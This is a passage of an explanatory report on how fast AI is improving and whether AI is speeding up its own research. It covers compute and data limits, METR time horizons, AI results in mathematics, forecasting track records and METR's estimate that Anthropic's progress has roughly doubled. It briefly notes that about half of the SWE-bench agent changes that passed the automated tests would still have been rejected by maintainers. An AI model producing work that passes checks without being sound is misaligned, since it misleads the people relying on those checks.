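Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. They also offer a reason for optimism. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed amount, they would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that make better use of it.

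The historical finding also relies on extrapolating very far from small models, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. It covers only the period up to 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. It also made the models more expensive to run.

### Tasks that only people can do

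People could be the bottleneck instead. In Tadepalli's model, the research tasks that only humans can do limit total research. An explosion requires the share of such tasks to shrink fast enough that this limit more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share from time horizons. The model assumes an AI can do every task up to a certain length, its time horizon, and none that are longer. Tadepalli uses the time people took on 96 test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people start with half of the work, they have 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three. Each doubling raises the limit on total research about tenfold.

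Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to software. With compute fixed, a doubling would take about nine and a half months. That pace is still fast enough to allow an explosion in most of the simulations. Human-only tasks were the sole obstacle in 7% of them. In 37%, the sole obstacle was that AI remained too expensive to run enough copies for all the newly automated work.

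This result depends on the assumption that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. An AI that can complete week-long software tasks might still be unable to choose between two research directions, even if an expert could do so in an hour. The result also depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for delays on others. If the tasks can't replace one another at all, unlimited AI labor on 90% of them raises research output only tenfold, not 370-fold.

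### Running out of text

Companies have trained language models mostly on text that people wrote. *AI Forecasting* cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that about 300 trillion tokens of good public text exist and that developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers could reuse that text to train the next model, but a larger model would need more data.

Developers can train on better text. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while the creators of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering text for quality to give a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data used after the main training run, such as practice problems, because AI could help produce more of it.

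Learning from its own attempts works best for an AI where a computer can check the answers. It can attempt a million programming problems and learn from the solutions that pass the tests. Ord notes that performance may level off in subjects with no such check, and that existing data leave out a lot of knowledge that people never put into words. AI research falls in between. A program can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model more efficiently, but only by training the model, so a shortage of data can turn into a shortage of compute.

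### How long a training run should take

Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. This trend can't continue for much longer, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If these make training three times as productive each year, an 18-month run achieves only as much as a six-month run that starts a year later and finishes on the same day. The best length in this example is about 11 months.

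*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the longest sensible training run at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later estimated about nine months, which leading companies would reach around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, companies will need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

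Faster progress makes shorter training runs worthwhile. If productivity rose tenfold a year in the example, the best length would drop to about five months. An intelligence explosion would therefore shorten the wait between models, but each model would improve less than it would with a longer run. Suppose a company's algorithms become ten times more efficient while its hardware stays the same. It could train a model as good as the last one in a tenth of the time, or a much better one in the same time. Training time would rule out a takeoff in days that relied on repeatedly training large new models, but it would still allow several generations in a year.

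### How fast is compute growing?

The fixed stock of hardware in these models is a simplification. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

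In January 2026, the world's AI computing power was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of another two million in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second.

At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase in computing hardware takes two and a half years, so hardware couldn't keep pace with a sudden 900-fold increase in research labor. Even if every idea needs its own compute-heavy test, the number of tests could still more than double each year, and AI would keep improving quickly, though without an explosion.

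Electricity, money and construction time all limit how long this growth can last:

- **Power:** The chips in use in January needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. A hundred times as many would need over 1,000 gigawatts, roughly double the average electricity use of the United States, although newer chips do more with each watt. The largest data center's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports.
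- **Money:** Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of the spending. Growth could slow abruptly if they lost confidence.
- **Construction:** Larger projects take longer to plan and build. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for the delays moves that to about 2035.

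Local opposition adds to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

A company can still expand its biggest training run faster than its total stock of chips grows, by giving that run a larger share of its chips. That leaves fewer chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

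### How much room is left in software?

Even with plenty of experiments, self-improvement would stop if there were nothing left to improve. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on AI and graphics software, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that the human brain is already close to the best that ordinary hardware can do. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell replies that this estimate treats the brain's connections as simple on-off switches, when each does something more like a multiplication, which takes far more energy.

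He makes a similar argument about learning. He estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 calculations in its first 30 years. In 2023, AI systems trained with about that much compute already had many human abilities, which suggested to him that their learning methods weren't drastically worse than the brain's. If the brain's hardware and its way of learning both leave little room for improvement, an AI can't become thousands of times more efficient by rewriting its own code.

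One reader objected that an AI doesn't need to be more efficient than a brain, because a superintelligence could "make a brain the size of a factory". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can't far surpass people. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 10 gigawatts that AI chips used in January could power 500 million brains. But the objection does little to support foom, because the factory would take time to build.

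The energy argument also has little bearing on software. All human brains use roughly the same amount of power, yet some people make far more scientific discoveries than others.

Cannell's own figures suggest that today's learning methods could be improved to need much less data. He estimates that a person processes the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime. GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as many, and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000 times as many. Cannell sees this as a trade-off, since the same compute could train a much larger model on much less text. But he acknowledges that the brain, which learns well from that little data, is strong evidence for other ways of using the same compute.

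The room for improvement also depends on how much compute the first AI able to automate research needs. Cannell expected human-level AI to take about as much training compute as GPT-4, close to his estimate for the brain, which would leave little room. Davidson and Houlden assume a much higher figure, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On that trend, the largest training runs of 2026 use more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, so there is probably considerable room before AI learns as efficiently as the brain, and the brain may not be the limit. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's way of learning, and researchers might need a great many experiments to find one as good.

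## How fast have AI capabilities grown, and who predicted it?

So far, none of these limits has visibly slowed AI. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, the best-known public measure of its progress, now doubles every three or four months. Researchers' first estimate of the doubling time, in 2025, was about seven months. In the second half of 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most forecasters expected slower progress. The best-known fast forecast, AI 2027, was too high for 2025, and its accuracy for 2026 depends on the measure used.

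### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

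A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon has an even chance of success across two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

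| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a work week |

METR originally estimated that AI's task horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. At that pace, AI needs about 19 months to get from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, compared with just over three years at the old pace.

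The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given its harder tasks to its stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

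A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The chart overstates the gains of the earlier models and understates those of the later ones.

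METR has also struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. A month later, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in that range at least once. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

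Longer tasks may not fix the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argues that very few tasks are inherently a year long. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If that were completely true, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

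### What the tests leave out

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, require no knowledge of earlier work, and have answers that a program can check. Most real work isn't like that. A March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* covers code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which they fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. A change can fix the bug and still be badly written or break something that the tests don't cover.

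The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results matter for takeoff because AI research also requires judgment, for example in choosing research directions.

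Companies' own data also support this. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their AI does internally. A horizon here is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Naam estimated the METR-style horizon from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and found that it was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

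Factors of 33 and 41 are about five doublings, so real work would be only a year and a half behind the benchmark if it followed the same trend. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and the benchmark figure is an extrapolation. Still, a 40-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can take over an employee's week of work.

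### Did progress speed up?

Progress in programming and mathematics clearly sped up around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a fixed date. The paper then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

A single straight line fit three measures poorly: METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), a mathematics index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best overall fit used two lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

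The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. A model gets five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. Companies haven't trained their models for such conditions, which might explain the steady trend. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

This was a real acceleration, but people caused most of it by finding a better way to train models. It isn't evidence that AI had started to improve itself. It isn't evidence against that either, because several curves that keep bending upward fit the data almost as well as the two lines.

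Growth on the public ECI did not change pace again in early 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a gain of about 1.4 points a month. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at about 161, a gain of 11 points in eight months, which is almost exactly the same rate. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos made six months' worth of progress in two months. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version weights programming by AI agents more heavily. He thinks the jump is more likely to be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run, than the start of a feedback loop.

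Two reasonable indexes can disagree like this because nobody has a natural unit of ability. A thermometer's degrees are all the same size, but a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues. So a claim that growth is "exponential" or "accelerating" is always about a particular measure.

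### Mathematics

The most dramatic results have been in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish a better model from a slightly worse one.

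One response is to set problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection now includes open problems whose answers a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians have looked for one for decades, but a computer could check a proposed grid in a moment.

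AI also began to solve open problems that mathematicians had chosen for their importance. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

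The 372 came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, so it made no publishable progress on more than 90% of them. But a mathematician who settled one in ten of the important open problems they tried would be the most successful in history, and the model could attempt thousands at once.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the effect on the field as a whole by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, so the rate was 16 times the old record. The Riemann hypothesis was among the problems to fall, to Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models.

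A count like this doesn't distinguish a famous problem that turns out to be easy from one that needs a new theory. But counterexamples, which can be found by luck, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

### Have discoveries sped up elsewhere?

An AI could do well on tests without adding much to what people know. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush therefore looked for changes in the rate of discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI. They found a sharp acceleration in computer security, a milder one in mathematics, and none in the design of faster algorithms.

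The table shows how many security flaws four software makers disclosed. cURL is a program for transferring data, and OpenSSL encrypts internet traffic.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 |

By one count, the number of known flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose 10%. Attacks may lag behind discoveries. Many of the new flaws are also minor, including 12 of the 15 in cURL that people credited AI with finding. Some of the increase in known flaws may also come from companies spending more to find them, because they expect attackers to have AI too.

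In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted each month nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but solutions to problems on established lists became only slightly more frequent. By August, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. By the end of November, AI had helped to solve two more, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids.

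Progress in algorithms is the kind most relevant to an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and Rush tracked seven algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from software alone since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Annual releases of Gurobi, a program that solves planning problems, were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than the ones before. AI set some records in competitions to train small models quickly, but the improvements were not unusually large by historical standards.

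One of the seven changed completely within months. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by just 0.0024, to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the true value is exactly 9/4. The proof lowered the best known value about 50 times as much as the previous six improvements combined. The exponent concerns extremely large grids, so the result matters more for mathematics than for speeding up AI in practice.

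The flat trends for practical algorithms are evidence against a strong feedback loop, at least among public discoveries up to August. But AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep such discoveries secret, and Cunningham and Rush think it is quite plausible that discoveries are speeding up inside these companies.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

An AI that improves steadily can go from useless to useful at a job within a year. This could happen, for example, if the job has 20 steps, the AI must get all of them right, and its failure rate on each step halves every four months.

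| Month | Failure rate per step | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 16% | 3% |
| 8 | 8% | 19% |
| 12 | 4% | 44% |
| 16 | 2% | 67% |
| 20 | 1% | 82% |

The failure rate falls at the same pace throughout. Someone who tried the AI in month 4 and again in month 16 would see it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding, and might conclude there had been a breakthrough.

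The same arithmetic applies to the Tier 4 scores. In 14 months, the odds of solving a problem went from about 19 to 1 against to 40 to 1 in favor. If the odds had doubled every six weeks, the score would have been 5% at the start, 22% after three and a half months, 59% after seven, 89% after ten and a half, and 97.6% at the end. The real scores may not have followed that path, but the start and end points can be explained without a sudden jump.

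Mathematicians had built up a stock of open problems over decades or centuries, and many were presumably of similar difficulty for AI. Once a model was good enough to solve one, it could solve others too, and it could work on all of them at the same time. Part of the wave in 2026 may therefore have come from clearing this backlog, which can happen only once.

A smooth trend gives useful warning only if people know where the threshold is, and they often don't. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at first used METR's time horizon to predict when AI could replace all of a company's programmers. By August 2026 it thought this method had "huge weaknesses". One is that nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

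### A sudden leap or a gradual climb?

Yudkowsky expected one system to leap far ahead by improving itself, while Hanson expected many competitors to advance together. Christiano expects AI to transform the world very quickly, but only after slightly worse AI has already had large effects. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

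Christiano's term "slow" takeoff is misleading, because it describes what would be the fastest economic growth in history. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. In a slow takeoff it would double in four years, which requires growth of 19% a year. The definition rules out a jump straight from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling.

The history of technology offers some support for gradual change. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps and found only ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons, where a single event was worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. The acceleration that came with reasoning models was tiny by comparison, and Mythos was only about four months ahead of schedule even on Anthropic's index.

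The record up to December 2026 fits Christiano and Hanson better than Yudkowsky. Several large companies produced similar models within months of each other, and no small team left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his leap was always supposed to begin once AI could do the research by itself, which hasn't happened yet. But then the years before the leap can't count in favor of his theory either.

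Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded their forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Neither expected it to happen, but Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability, the result should at least double the odds a neutral observer gives to his view over Christiano's on this point.

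Christiano's economic test is still undecided. For a doubling of the world economy during 2030 to count as part of a slow takeoff, the economy would probably have to grow by an average of about 19% a year from 2026 through 2029.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Other forecasters were even more surprised by AI's gold medal at the Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8.6%. Superforecasters, despite their excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 2.3%.

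People who study AI progress professionally have also underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, she thought the figure would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. Older forecasts were often further off. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Cotra's 2020 report had a median date of 2050 for human-level AI, and that a later model by Davidson gave 2040. With updated data, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

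The same review finds that some very old forecasts hold up surprisingly well. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s by extrapolating computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 and got 2010, then revised his forecast to 2040 in 1999. This kind of extrapolation didn't reliably give the right decade, but it did better than the intuition that human-level AI was centuries away.

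In April 2025, Patel remarked that language models had memorized nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, hadn't made "a single new discovery". That was a reasonable puzzle at the time, but it no longer applied by the end of 2026.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which appeared just before the largest gains in capabilities, El Louadi (2025) saw signs of diminishing returns in AI research. He pointed out that annual spending on the research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

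MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with a maximum score of 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached it. But a smaller gain can eliminate a larger share of a model's errors. For example, a hypothetical model that goes from 44% to 60.1% gains 16.1 points and eliminates 29% of its errors, while one that goes from 88% to 91.6% gains only 3.6 points but eliminates 30%. Over the following months, gains grew on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where scores were still far from the maximum.

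El Louadi's argument that people, rather than AI, had driven progress up to 2025 is better supported, and it is consistent with Epoch AI's explanation for the acceleration in 2024. But he also wrote that no break in the trend had appeared, and Epoch AI found a break in three of its four measures.

Some enthusiasts have been wrong too. Cunningham and Rush quote the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August 2026 that AI would settle about 99% of the current open questions in mathematics by the end of the year. With a few weeks left, 68 of djbinder's top 100 problems were still open.

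Most predictions about acceleration itself are still unresolved. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a small survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. If AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, while the experts would hardly change theirs.

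### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its early predictions were somewhat too high. According to commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, but the actual score was about 75%. One commenter also doubted a curve associated with the scenario, on which AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of that year. GPT-5 could complete only 25-minute tasks at that rate. The commenter was right, since even Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour the following February.

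In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo, released a new forecasting model that moved the median date for full automation of programming from 2027 or 2028 to around 2032. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers completely.

That correction now looks like a mistake. In November 2026, the group concluded from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI had already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a speedup is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

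All of them now expect AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These dates come from several methods, with central estimates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The biggest influence on them was METR's assessment, which is a single, very uncertain estimate for one company. The group moved its forecast back by several years and then forward again within twelve months, so it may well have to move it again.

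AI 2027 is far ahead of reality by Naam's measure. At an 80% success rate, it implies task lengths more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. The two comparisons don't necessarily conflict, because AI could greatly speed up research by doing huge numbers of short tasks while people choose the directions and check the results. The length of the tasks AI can finish alone would then be a poor guide to how much faster the research is going.

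## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the change. The estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence for it. A faster pace also doesn't mean that progress would keep accelerating without more staff and hardware. Estimates from the two months before METR's assessment put the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, below the strength needed for that. They differ on how much stronger it would have to be, from less than twice as strong to as much as ten times as strong.

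### What the companies report

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day into its shared software as they had a few years earlier. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, according to Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company audited these figures, which it published days after filing to go public.

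Cunningham and colleagues cite a 100-fold increase in the share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models. This figure measures the company's input to AI research assistance, not the resulting output.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, have written nearly all of the world's machine code for decades. Line counts can also mislead, because AI may write longer code than a person would, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

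Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes four hours of a ten-hour research task and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the whole task still takes six and a half hours. The researcher uplift (how many times faster researchers get work done with AI than without it) is then only about 1.5.

But finishing tasks 1.5 times as fast would explain only a 1.5-fold increase in code per day, and Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much. Either they finish many more tasks or they put far more code into each one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that with an eightfold increase, standard economic models imply an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. In the simplest such model, the uplift is eight raised to the power of coding's share of the work, which is 2.3 if that share is 40%.

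Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If the AI's code were twice as long as necessary, the same formula would give 1.7. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Only Claude checked the mathematics.

### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

METR first tried to measure the effect directly in the first half of 2025. It gave experienced open-source developers a set of real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took about a fifth longer with AI, but believed that it had made them faster.

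AI has improved a lot since the trial, so we can learn little from it about how fast anyone works today. The result is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with better AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why they considered its results unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These were probably the developers AI helped most, so the trial would have underestimated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who volunteered. And it couldn't reliably time developers who had several AI agents working on different tasks at once.

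Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) reported in May that technical workers thought AI had made them a median of about three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for many quick tasks that are not very important. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

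METR had tentative reasons to think these answers were too high. The earlier trial gives another reason to doubt the 1.3 figure, since March 2025 falls within the months when AI was slowing that trial's developers down, although they were a different group doing different work.

Anthropic has been less careful with its own surveys. METR (2026) reviewed one from the company's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mostly because of other evidence. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

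In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. Seven months later, METR's assessment made large gains much easier to believe.

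### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven weeks of work with Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no money, but Anthropic let it use its models without charge, mostly to analyze the data. METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

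The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how quickly they have risen since. An acceleration of 1.9 means that if the index used to gain 10 points a year, it now gains 19.

| Measurement | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same comparison under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
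| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval in the first, because an interval covers only the noise within one analysis, not the uncertainty about which analysis to use. A value of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed.

METR suggested that its figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have actually accelerated more than the rest of the industry.

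AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a clear test of success. A company could double its pace on those tasks and continue at its usual pace on everything else.

The estimate of acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are also consistent with a one-time jump from Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the one-time jump a much less convincing explanation.

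### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

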